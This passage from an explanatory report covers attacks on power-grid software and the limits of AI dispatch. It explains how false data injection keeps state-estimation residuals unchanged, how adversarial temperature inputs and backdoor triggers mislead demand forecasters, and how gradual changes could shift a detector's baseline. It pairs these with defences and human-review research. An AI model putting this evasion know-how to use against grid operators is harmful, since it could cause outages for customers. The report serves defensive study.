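State-estimation software already looks for readings that don't fit the rest, because ordinary meters fail. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker could get past this check. They used a simplified, linear version of the calculation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x the unknown state of the network, and e the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that describes how the readings depend on the state, which follows from the layout of the lines and their electrical properties. The software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best and then calculates the residual

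‖z − Hx̂‖

which is the overall size of the gaps between the actual readings and those that x̂ would produce. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software concludes that at least one reading is bad.

Suppose two equally trustworthy meters measure the same quantity and should both read 10. If an attacker changes one of them to 12, the best estimate is 11, each reading differs from it by 1, and the residual is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the software raises an alarm. If the attacker changes both meters to 12, the best estimate is 12, which is further from the truth, but the residual is zero and the software raises no alarm.

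Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in a network of any size. Let a be the list of changes that the attacker makes to the readings, and c the resulting error in the estimate. If a = Hc, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖(z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual is the same as before, however large c is. In the two-meter example, H is a column of two ones, c is 2, and Hc adds 2 to each reading. In a larger network, the false readings fit the network equations as well as the true ones did, so a check based on those equations can't distinguish them.

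The match doesn't have to be exact, because the threshold must allow for ordinary meter errors. With a threshold of 0.5, changing only one of the two meters to 10.7 moves the estimate by 0.35 and gives a residual slightly below 0.5. In a longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed that when an attacker controls too few meters for an exact match, there is an upper limit to the error they can introduce without exceeding the threshold.

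They also tested how many meters an attacker would need, using standard model networks of 9 to 300 buses, which are connection points such as substations. In the largest model, which has 1,122 meters, four well-chosen meters were enough to shift some part of the estimate undetected, and about ten were typically enough to shift one particular value by a set amount. An attacker limited to randomly chosen meters would need 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

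The numbers are small because a change at one substation directly affects only the readings nearby. In these models, a change at a substation connected to the network by a single line affects just four readings: the flow at each end of the line, and the power entering or leaving the network at each of the two substations the line connects.

The attacker must know H, which requires a detailed description of the network, and must be able to change readings at several chosen sites before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get H by breaking into the control centre, but someone with that much access might have simpler ways to do damage. In the 2011 version, they call the attacks practical and easy for anyone who has the network description and controls the meters, but conclude that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks and that the attacks pose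 no immediate threat to power grids. Both claims can be true because this access is hard to get.

The experiments also used a linear approximation of the power-flow equations, which are nonlinear. They tested whether an attacker could shift the estimate, but did not simulate how dispatch software or operators would have responded. A false estimate might hide an overloaded line, or lead operators to reduce the flow on a line that was within its limits. Whether either mistake caused an outage would depend on how much spare capacity the grid had.

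### Altered temperatures in demand forecasts

Demand forecasts may be easier to attack, because the temperature data they use often comes from outside weather services and the attacker doesn't need to know the layout of the network. Researchers at the University of Washington simulated such attacks in two 2019 studies. The forecasting models they attacked are now old, but the weakness they exploited is general.

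A forecasting model that is accurate on ordinary data can still be easy to mislead, because random errors in its inputs partly cancel, while an attacker can choose errors that all push the forecast in the same direction. Suppose a winter demand forecast uses 24 hourly temperatures and falls by 20 MW for every degree added to any one of them. If each temperature is wrong by 2 degrees in a random direction, the typical error in the forecast is 20 × 2 × √24, or about 200 MW. If an attacker raises all 24 temperatures by 2 degrees, the forecast is 20 × 2 × 24 = 960 MW too low.

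Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss demand and weather data, then altered the temperature inputs by at most 4°F (2.2°C). The simulated attacker did not know the models' parameters. In one version of the attack, the attacker could build a similar model from historical data, and in the other, the attacker could send inputs to the real model and see its forecasts. The table gives the average percentage error.

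| Model | Clean inputs | Attacker with historical data | Attacker who can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The middle column probably overstates what an attacker could do, because the substitute model was trained on exactly the same records as the real one. Chen and colleagues note that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. Still, changes of at most 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system whose demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

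They then fed the false forecasts into a simplified Swiss power system with seven generators and no network limits. When the attacker raised the forecast, the software started unneeded plants. On some days this added up to four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost. When the attacker lowered the forecast, too few plants were running. Over ten weeks of test data, the simulated operator had to disconnect customers on 27% of days in one version of the attack and 31% in the other. On 86–90% of days, the scheduled plants could not change their output quickly enough to follow real demand.

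The second study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added a network, using two standard test models, the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus systems. On the 14-bus system, the researchers simulated 122 days, none of which involved load shedding when the forecasts used clean data. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could alter temperature data by up to 5°F (2.8°C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of those days. Altering the forecast for a single location was enough to cause it on more than 40. For the 118-bus system, the study illustrates only one day. The false forecasts led the software to leave several generators off, and the simulation ended with overloaded lines and disconnected customers.

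Both model grids had enough plants to meet demand, with generating capacity of more than 1.5 times the yearly peak. The simulated shortages arose because the commitment software had not scheduled the right plants a day ahead.

The results are hard to apply to real grids. The simulated operator held reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, or at most about 285 MW on the Swiss system, while forecast errors exceeded 1,000 MW. It could not revise the schedule during the day, start fast gas turbines or buy power from neighbours. Real operators can do all three, so the frequency of load shedding reflects the fragility of a fixed day-ahead schedule more than the likelihood of a blackout. The studies also assume that the attacker can already alter the weather data.

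*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) traces how attacks on demand forecasts can disrupt the reconnection of customers on a local network after an outage. An operator reconnecting customers in stages has to estimate how much power each group will draw. If the estimate is too low, their demand could overload the equipment again. The paper also notes that many forecasting models now run on cloud platforms, where an attacker may be able to query them without breaking into the utility's own network. That would give the attacker the access that Chen and colleagues assumed in the last column of the table.

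### Poisoned records and hidden triggers

A forecasting model learns whatever its training records contain, including false entries. Suppose an attacker lowers 30% of a utility's records of cold-evening demand by 10%. A model that learns the average of those records will forecast about 3% too little on cold evenings. In the invented grid, with demand of 50 GW, the forecast would be 1.5 GW too low, which is half of the reserve.

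*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests one remedy, robust regression, on a standard regression model of demand. Robust regression limits the influence of records that lie far from the general pattern, whereas ordinary least-squares fitting gives outliers the most weight because it squares the errors. If demand was really about 40 GW on five past evenings, but the records show 39, 40, 40, 41 and a falsified 20, the least-squares estimate is their average, 36 GW. The median, the simplest robust alternative, is still 40 GW. But robust methods need most of the data to be sound, so the median would also be wrong if the attacker had falsified three of the five records in the same way.

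Backdoor attacks are a more deliberate form of poisoning. The attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some of the training records and changes the outcomes that follow it in those records. The trained model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its live inputs, then produces the forecast that the attacker chose. Testing the model on clean past data would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

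*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the 2019 studies, describes a backdoor attack on models that forecast the output of small generators in local networks. Optimisation software uses these forecasts to operate the network. Earlier backdoor attacks on forecasting models aimed to produce a simple false pattern, but this one was designed to produce the false forecast that would most disrupt operations. In simulations of three operating tasks, it caused more disruption than earlier attacks. The team also found that a larger forecast error doesn't necessarily do more damage, because timing matters. This gives grid operators another reason to judge forecasts by their accuracy in the hours with the least spare capacity.

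For this attack to work, the attacker must get false records into the training data and later insert the trigger into the live inputs. The simulated attacker did not know how the forecasting model worked, but could observe its inputs and outputs and those of the optimisation software. Few outsiders would have all of this access, though an employee or a supplier might. A utility that often retrains its models on data from thousands of customer devices gives an attacker more opportunities to contaminate the training data.

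### Detectors for newer forecasting models

Some recent forecasting models, called time-series language models, adapt the technology behind chatbots to series of numbers. They can forecast a customer's demand from little or no previous data about that customer. That could help forecast demand from new data centres, but these models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

One defence is a separate program that checks the inputs before the forecaster uses them. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a detector, tested only on public data, that engineers can add to an existing model. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) also try to repair suspicious inputs so that forecasting can continue. Six small programs each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the timing of the data or the consistency of the forecasts, and a seventh combines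 their results. If the seventh rejects an input, the repair step finds a similar clean stretch of the same customer's history and uses it to determine how much of the suspicious signal to smooth away.

The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 for every combination of three energy datasets and two kinds of attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and its maximum is 1. The repair step cut a measure of the difference between the altered and original inputs by up to 83%. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within a 16-millisecond limit that the team took from a standard for control messages. That speed could matter for automatic battery control, but not for a forecast that runs once an hour.

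A detector that scores well on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms in service, because attacks are rare. A hypothetical detector that catches 91% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of clean inputs has an F1 score of 0.91 on a test set that is half attacks. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack in service, a million inputs would contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch 91 of them and raise about 90,000 false alarms, and operators would soon ignore it. Any detector that monitors a constant stream of mostly clean data faces this problem.

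Record weather may be even harder to handle, because a detector looks for inputs that differ from the usual pattern, and real demand on the coldest evening in 20 years differs from it too. Shi and colleagues designed their detector to allow for genuine changes in conditions, and their tests cover diverse patterns of use. However, a customer's history contains nothing similar to an evening colder than any on record. A repair based on the closest match could remove a real surge in demand, and the forecast would then be too low when accuracy mattered most.

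An attacker may also change the data slowly. In this design, each accepted input is added to the recent history used to check the next one, so a series of small alterations, each of them accepted, could shift the detector's baseline for normal data. Shi and colleagues list gradual shifts among the possible attacks, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings.

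### What has happened on real grids

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, traced most of its odd prices to faulty data in its dispatch software, and its account mentions no attack. Some of these errors lasted more than six months even though nobody was trying to hide them, so an attacker who kept false values plausible might go undetected for at least as long. But these errors were found through their effect on prices, and the ones that lasted longest may have been the least harmful.

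The search tool that ERCOT is developing combines machine learning with statistical tests, one of which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. Such a test will detect a plant that suddenly reports ten times its usual output, but not false values that stay within the usual range.

The best-documented recent attack on an energy system took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that connect each site to the local network operator, so the operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely.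 The farms kept generating and the grid remained stable. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the campaign also reached a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system there. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short, and customers did not lose heat. CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

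The official findings describe attackers who destroyed equipment settings and data, but report no manipulation of a forecast. An operator can see when a farm stops reporting, but a farm that reports a false output looks normal. Lost readings also make false ones harder to detect. If one of the two meters in the earlier example stops reporting, the estimate will always match the remaining meter, even if that meter is wrong.

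Cyberattacks have caused blackouts by means other than manipulating data. Shi and colleagues cite Industroyer, a malicious program that triggered a blackout in 2016 by sending commands to grid equipment. An attacker who can open switches directly has little need to distort a forecast and hope that the operator makes a mistake.

None of these official accounts or studies documents a confirmed attack that manipulated a grid forecast. The closest example is a 2018 event at a load-forecasting company, which the robust-regression paper mentions among those that drew attention to cyberattacks. But an attack on such a company could steal data or interrupt its service without changing a forecast. The evidence that data manipulation can lead to shortages therefore comes from simulations.

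The absence of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a manipulated forecast would look much like an ordinary forecast error, and investigators would need logs to tell the two apart. In Poland, the attackers reset the devices they had used to enter the farms' networks, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of those devices.

### Defences and their limits

Redundant sensors help if the attacker can't reach all of them. In the two-meter example, securing one meter keeps an attacker from moving the other very far without causing an alarm. Similarly, if the secured meters in a whole network could determine its entire state by themselves, any change of the form a = Hc would have to alter at least one of them. The operator needs roughly one well-placed secure meter for each unknown, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest model that Liu and colleagues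 tested. This would be a large project, but much less work than securing every meter.

Shared weaknesses can cancel the benefit of redundancy. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of two independent meters, the chance of breaking into both is 0.25%, but it rises to 5% if the meters use the same password. CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, and many of the damaged devices in Poland still had their factory-set logins.

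Authentication lets the receiver verify who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. It would stop someone who intercepts a weather forecast and alters the temperatures before they reach the utility. But it can't help if the attacker controls the meter or the weather company's own system, since the false data would carry a valid signature. It also has to be switched on. Some of the Polish controllers could check that new internal software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had enabled this function on any of them, and a flaw in it would have let an attacker bypass the check.

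Physical plausibility checks compare data with what is possible or likely. A solar farm can't generate at midnight, and power flowing into a substation must roughly equal the power flowing out. Such rules catch faults and crude attacks with little effort, and would probably have caught some of ERCOT's bad inputs sooner. To detect false readings that fit the network equations, the operator has to compare them with something outside those equations, such as the weather at a wind farm or a town's usual demand. These comparisons are imprecise. A 4°F change in a temperature forecast did great damage in the Swiss simulation, yet forecasts from two legitimate weather services can differ by that much on an ordinary day.

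Tightening a check to catch smaller changes produces more false alarms. If the operator sets the residual threshold so that clean data exceed it 1% of the time, and the software runs every minute, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day. A looser threshold interrupts staff less often but lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

Operators can also limit the harm from undetected false data by using the median of several forecasts instead of the average. If three weather services predict −8°C, −7°C and −2°C, the average is about −5.7°C, but the median is −7°C, and an attacker who controls one service can't push the median outside the range of the other two. This works only if the services are independent, and many of them start from the same estimate of the atmosphere. ERCOT points out that data nobody considered sensitive may need better security and redundancy once a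 machine-learning program uses them for critical decisions.

Comparing the forecast with actual demand during the day catches errors from any source. If someone has lowered the forecast for the whole day, demand will already exceed it in the morning. The operator would then have several hours before the evening peak to start faster plants or buy power from neighbouring grids, though it might be too late to start a large steam plant that had gone cold.

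## How AI dispatch fails when conditions change

A dispatch program can send plants the wrong instructions even if every measurement and forecast is correct. This can happen with a machine-learning model when conditions on the grid have changed since it was trained, for example because a line is out of service, hot weather has lowered another line's limit, or demand is higher than anything in the training data. The operators described so far still use conventional software for central dispatch, so the evidence on machine-learning dispatch comes almost entirely from simulations.

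### The dispatch problem

Economic dispatch minimises the cost of generation while total output matches the net load and every plant stays within its limits. Two other constraints matter in the examples below:

- Line limits: |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l, where fₗ is the flow on the line and Fₗ the most it can safely carry.
- Reserves: Σ rᵢ ≥ R, where R is the required reserve and rᵢ the extra power that plant i could deliver in time. A plant's reserve can't exceed the gap between its present and maximum output.

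The exact (AC) power flow equations are slow to solve on a large network, so operators often use a linear (DC) approximation.

The main attraction of machine learning in dispatch is speed. *AI for Power Systems* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports cutting the time for one calculation, which allows for possible equipment failures, from more than 2.5 hours to under 10 milliseconds. These are a developer's own figures and exclude training time.

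### How a model learns to dispatch

A supervised model learns from solved examples. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared about a dozen methods in *ML-OPF-Bench*, using standard test networks of 30, 118 and 300 buses. For each network, they varied customers' demand at random up to 50,000 times, solved each case with conventional software and discarded those without a solution. The models trained on 10,000 of these cases. Most received only the demand at each bus and learned to reproduce the power output that the solver assigned to each plant. A trained model needs only a few rounds of multiplication and addition to produce a dispatch, but this arithmetic does not guarantee that the dispatch meets the constraints.

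Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples. The program tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for each, typically

reward = −(cost) − λ × (size of any violations)

Over many trials, the program learns a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state of the grid. The policy it learns depends heavily on λ, the penalty for breaking a grid limit. If removing the last megawatt of an overload costs $40 an hour and the penalty for leaving it is $30, the policy with the highest reward leaves the line overloaded. Some methods adjust the penalty automatically during training. According to *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), the safety guarantees of these methods hold only on average and in the long run, and the program still breaks limits frequently while it learns.

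### Speed, cost and violations on test networks

The table gives results for the 300-bus network with the full AC equations, under conditions like those in training. The cost gap is the difference from the conventional solver's cost. The violation score adds up the average worst breach of each kind of limit, so zero means no breaches.

| Method | Average error in plant output | Cost gap | Violation score | Time per case |
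|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.6% | −0.03% | 0.57 | 27 ms |
| Neural network | 4.0% | +0.70% | 0.45 | 18 ms |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | +4.7% | 4.11 | 18 ms |
| Neural network followed by a solver | 1.2% | +0.12% | 0.07 | 1,553 ms |

Linear regression almost matched the optimal cost but broke limits. For example, moving 100 MW of production between two equally priced plants leaves the cost unchanged but can overload a line. A cost well below the optimum is usually a sign that the dispatch breaks limits, because the solver has already found the cheapest dispatch that respects them. On the 30-bus network, the reinforcement-learning policy's cost was 18% below the optimum, and its violations were large. The benchmark tested only one version of reinforcement learning, without exhaustive tuning, so these poor results may not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

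The time saved is about 1.5 seconds per case, which hardly matters for dispatch that runs every five minutes. It would matter more for studying thousands of possible failures, or on real networks with many thousands of buses. But violations also tend to increase with network size. *LUMINA* (2026) reports a violation measure (on a different scale from the table's) of at most 0.17 for networks of up to 57 buses, 0.69 for 118 buses, 15.4 for 500 and 15.6 for 2,000.

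Liu, He and colleagues then changed the conditions on the 118-bus network without retraining the models. When they roughly doubled the random variation in demand, errors, violations and cost gaps typically grew two- to threefold. Their second test combined much heavier demand with different operating limits. The neural network's error rose from 0.3% to 87% with the AC equations, and from 0.7% to 78% with the DC approximation. Networks trained with penalties for breaking limits did about as badly, because the penalties reflected the old limits. Only two methods kept violations low, and both recalculated the dispatch using the new limits. Because demand and limits changed together, it is unclear which contributed more to the failures.

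### What makes a model rigid

Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW carries power from cheap plants to a city that uses 1,500 MW. The cheap plants can send 950 MW, so an AI dispatch model learns to use all of it and to take the remaining 550 MW from expensive plants in the city. On a hot, still day the wires shed less heat, and the line's limit falls to 800 MW. The model still schedules 950 MW because its only input is demand, which hasn't changed. A separate program that compares the schedule with the current limit finds the 150 MW overload before any instruction goes out. The operator can then cut the flow to 800 MW and raise the city's plants to 700 MW. If the city plants' power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour, the change adds $6,000 an hour.

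The check works only if someone has entered the new limit. Changes to limits are becoming routine. In December 2021, FERC ordered US transmission providers to adjust line ratings for air temperature and gave them three years to comply (Slate, Parisot et al., 2024, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*).

A model can also use an outdated network layout. If two identical parallel lines share 1,000 MW, each carries 500 MW, and if one fails, the other carries all of it. A dispatch that was safe in the morning can therefore be unsafe in the afternoon, even with the same demand and plants. Training on every layout is impractical because the 300-bus network has 411 lines, which gives 411 ways to lose one line and 84,255 ways to lose two.

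Graph neural networks take the grid's layout as an input, so their input at least reflects a missing line. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained models only on intact networks and tested them on cases with one outage. The models could adapt without retraining, but performed poorly on one dataset, where power flowed in patterns very different from those in training. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) tested a model on a much larger network of 9,241 buses, removing one random branch at a time, but included only outages for which the simplified problem had an optimal solution and the equations were numerically well behaved. These outages are probably easier to handle than the excluded ones, for which an operator most needs help.

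*Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result. The study trained eight kinds of neural network to calculate power flows on a small 14-bus system, then tested them on up to 50 layouts. When both the layout and the pattern of demand changed, none of the models produced a single result that met the study's "practical" standard, even though that standard allowed errors in the power balance up to twice the size of typical demand. The models also performed poorly under less drastic changes. Even when the training data included all 50 layouts, at most 19% of results passed. The study bears on dispatch only indirectly, because these models calculate flows for a given dispatch and do not choose one.

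AI dispatch can also fail when the model's objective omits a danger that arose after training. Suppose engineers trained a model when nearly all power came from large spinning generators. They had no reason to include a minimum for rotational energy, because there was always plenty. Years later, the cheapest dispatch uses mostly solar farms and batteries, and rotational energy has halved, so the grid's frequency falls twice as fast after the loss of a large plant. The dispatch still meets every constraint the engineers included, so it would pass a check against those constraints.

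Retraining can be too slow to help, because a line's limit can change within the hour. At the 1.55 seconds per case in the table, solving 12,000 new cases one after another would take about five hours. Engineers could spread the work over many computers, but they would still have to train the new model, test it and get it approved. Liu, He and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more training data, and some kinds of violation fell much more slowly than the average error.

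Perhaps the most dangerous fault is that an ordinary neural network gives no sign that conditions differ from those it was trained on. It returns a precise figure for each plant whether its typical error is 0.3% or 87%. Engineers can add a warning, for example by measuring how far today's demand lies from the training data or by comparing several models. Neither method would help in the hot-day example, because demand was ordinary and only the limit had changed. Models that all lack the limit as an input would produce the same overload.

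Conventional software and human operators can be rigid as well. An optimiser accounts for only the dangers that engineers have written into it, and the tools PJM used in the 2022 windstorm allowed for only one failure at a time. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) includes tests of two rule-based programs that relieve overloads by switching connections. Both did worse when unplanned outages occurred, especially the "greedy" one. An operator who has relieved an overload the same way for years may try that method again after a change in the network has made it useless. The case against learned dispatch is therefore the narrower one that it can be harder to update. When a line's limit falls, a conventional optimiser needs one number changed, while a learned model may need new training data or even a new design.

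### Repairs, fallbacks and proofs

Feasibility repair adjusts a model's proposal until it meets chosen constraints. The simplest kind restores the power balance. Suppose the net load is 920 MW, and a model proposes 300 MW from a plant with a maximum of 500 MW and 500 MW from a plant with a maximum of 900 MW. The proposal is 120 MW short and the plants have 600 MW of unused capacity, so the repair moves each plant a fifth of the way to its maximum. The first plant then produces 340 MW and the second 580 MW, for a total of 920 MW.

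Reserves need a different adjustment. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023) gives an example with two plants, A and B, scaled here to megawatts. Each can produce 1,000 MW and provide up to 500 MW of reserve. Demand is 1,100 MW and the required reserve is 800 MW. The model proposes 150 MW from A and 950 MW from B, which meets demand. But A can provide only 500 MW of reserve and B only 50 MW, for a total of 550 MW. The repair moves 250 MW of production from B to A. A then produces 400 MW and can provide 500 MW of reserve, while B produces 700 MW and can provide 300 MW, which meets the 800 MW requirement.

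*Optimization Learning* (2025) builds both repairs into the model, which trains with them and still runs in milliseconds. Neither repair accounts for line limits, and shifting 250 MW from one plant to another could easily overload a line. *Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids* (2022) also points out that repair works best when the first proposal is nearly right. Sometimes there isn't enough usable generation to repair the dispatch. If the city's plants in the hot-day example could produce only 650 MW, no dispatch would both serve 1,500 MW of demand and keep the line within 800 MW. Someone would have to find another 50 MW or disconnect customers.

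A conventional solver can take over when a proposal fails its checks. In the benchmark's AC tests, every proposal failed, so the solver ran every time and the learned model saved little or no work. On the 300-bus network, the solver itself failed in 108 of 1,000 cases, even though the team had already discarded cases with no solution. The solver therefore needs its own backup, such as the last safe dispatch or manual instructions. The fallback also has to be ready in time. If operators buy only enough computing capacity for a system in which the learned model handles most cases, a storm that sends every case to the solver could overload it.

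Formal verification proves a bound on how badly a neural network could break a limit for any input in a chosen range, whereas a test of 1,000 cases can miss the worst one. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) used this method during training to reduce the worst-case violation on power grids of 300 and 793 buses. The proof covers only the range, limits and equations that the engineers specified. If they had proved that the flow to the city never exceeds 960 MW, the proof would remain correct when the limit fell to 800 MW, but it would not show that the flow stays within the new limit.

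Engineers can also limit which actions the program may take. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a design in which a learned policy proposes an action, and a separate program simulates its effect and blocks it if the result is unsafe. Policies without this shield were brittle under stress, and safety rules alone were too cautious. Such fixed rules seem more dependable than learned safety scores. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), adding a learned safety score sometimes increased violations. The best version, which also used a language model to correct risky choices, still had a voltage violation rate of 1.4%.

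Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a rule lets the program change each plant's output by at most 50 MW per five-minute run. This would limit a large error, but if cheap power from one plant were causing a 150 MW overload, relieving it would take three runs, or about 15 minutes, unless a person intervened. A shield that simulates actions and blocks unsafe ones also needs its simulation to match the real grid. It can't catch an overload that false measurements hide, and a simulation of one operator's actions leaves out how other automated systems will react to them.

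### Human review

Operators could catch some of the errors that automatic checks miss, such as overlooking a danger that nobody wrote into the constraints. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how this should work when lines become overloaded. A dispatcher monitors the grid at five-minute resolution and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for an alternative. Whether this prevents errors depends on how much time dispatchers have, what the software explains, how readily they agree with it, and whether they could still do the job without it.

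Operators' hardest constraint close to real time is how little time they have. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, to think aloud as they worked. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but the pressure to act rises. The day before, an operator can compare plans for several weather scenarios. During a sudden outage, there may be time for only one quick calculation, and the paper's proposed design limits it to less than five minutes. If checking a dispatch by hand takes ten minutes and a new one arrives every five, the operator can't review them all.

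Operators also have other work that needs their attention. Through interviews and questionnaires, Svensson found that a more volatile grid has shifted control-room operators' tasks from monitoring to action. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, gives an example in which operators face 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. His proposed assistant would summarise the alarms and suggest actions, such as a new dispatch, for the operator to confirm with yes or no. This would save time, but it would also make it easy for operators to agree without checking.

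Overreliance is easy to miss in ordinary performance figures. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a dispatch model is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. An operator who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time, but with an overreliance of 100%. An operator who catches ten of the 20 errors but rejects 30 good recommendations will have a lower accuracy, though the errors caught may have mattered far more. Legal authority to overrule the model doesn't solve this problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people who kept the final say still came to rely too much on an algorithm.

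Explanations may help less than hoped. In *From Text to Trust*, participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's written analysis to the AI's recommendation made no significant difference to their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Dispatch operators would probably benefit more from information they can verify, such as "this line will carry 950 MW and its current limit is 800 MW".

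The best control-room study of such a tool is *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). It tested TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines up to a day ahead. GridOptions gives several options with evidence for and against each, partly to discourage operators from agreeing automatically. All eight senior operators who used the tool took part. They worked through 11 small tasks, scored 90 out of 100 on average, and rated their trust in AI at a moderate 69. Three of them then used the tool more freely and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their strong performance.

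These results are encouraging about whether operators can use the tool, but the study couldn't measure overreliance because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the operators never received a poor recommendation. The study also didn't put them under heavy workload or stress.

Other experiments are smaller or less like grid operation. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested an early neural-network adviser for equipment failures with one participant in a pilot study. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) had 92 participants in four groups of 23, one of which had AI support, but they ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and their average age was 25. A review of the wider research, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found that most studies used novices and about a third only simulated the AI.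 These studies do not establish how often an experienced dispatcher would accept a bad recommendation.

Loss of practice would make review weaker over time. An operator who used to work out several redispatches a week may work out only a few a year once software proposes them, and will have the least practice in the unusual conditions where the software is most likely to fail. This argument is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it from the energy sector. *Human AI Collaboration in Safety Critical Operational Decision Making*, an exploratory thesis, identifies skill loss as a risk based on three interviews, one of them with an AI security researcher. Operators already train for rare emergencies on simulators. Adding drills in which the AI is unavailable or gives plausible but wrong advice would keep the skill in use and provide the figures on overreliance that the TenneT study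 lacks.

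## What happens when many automated systems react together

An operator who reviews a dispatch recommendation is judging only one program. Batteries, car chargers, building controls and trading programs belong to many other owners, and no dispatcher approves their actions. Even if each one acts sensibly by itself, their responses to the same price, forecast or software update can add up to a change that nobody intended and the operator did not plan for.

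### How small decisions add up

Take 100,000 home chargers of 7 kW, and suppose each car needs three hours of charging a day. If the cars charged at random times around the clock, an eighth of them would be charging at any moment, and they would draw about 88 MW. That demand would also be very steady. For N chargers of power P, each charging with probability p independently of the others, the standard deviation is

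P × √(N × p × (1 − p))

which here comes to about 0.7 MW.

Now suppose electricity becomes cheap at 11:30 p.m. and every charger starts then. Demand rises by 100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW. On the 50-hertz grid in the first frequency example, which held 150 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy, the frequency would start to fall by about 0.12 hertz per second, more than half as fast as after the loss of a 1.2 GW plant. Three hours later, the cars all finish charging together and demand falls by 700 MW.

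Spreading the starts over time removes the jump much more easily than it removes the peak:

| When the chargers start | Steepest rise | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| All at 11:30 p.m. | 700 MW at once | 700 MW |
| At random over 10 minutes | 70 MW per minute | 700 MW |
| At random over 3 hours | 4 MW per minute | 700 MW, briefly |
| At random over 6 hours | 2 MW per minute | 350 MW |
| In two groups 3 hours apart, each spread over 10 minutes | 35 MW per minute | 350 MW |

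Random start times lower the peak only if they are spread over a longer period than the cars take to charge. Spreading them over six hours halves the peak, but if the cheap period also lasts six hours, the last cars finish three hours after it ends. Charging the cars in two groups produces the same peak and finishes at about 5:40 a.m., but someone has to assign each car to a group.

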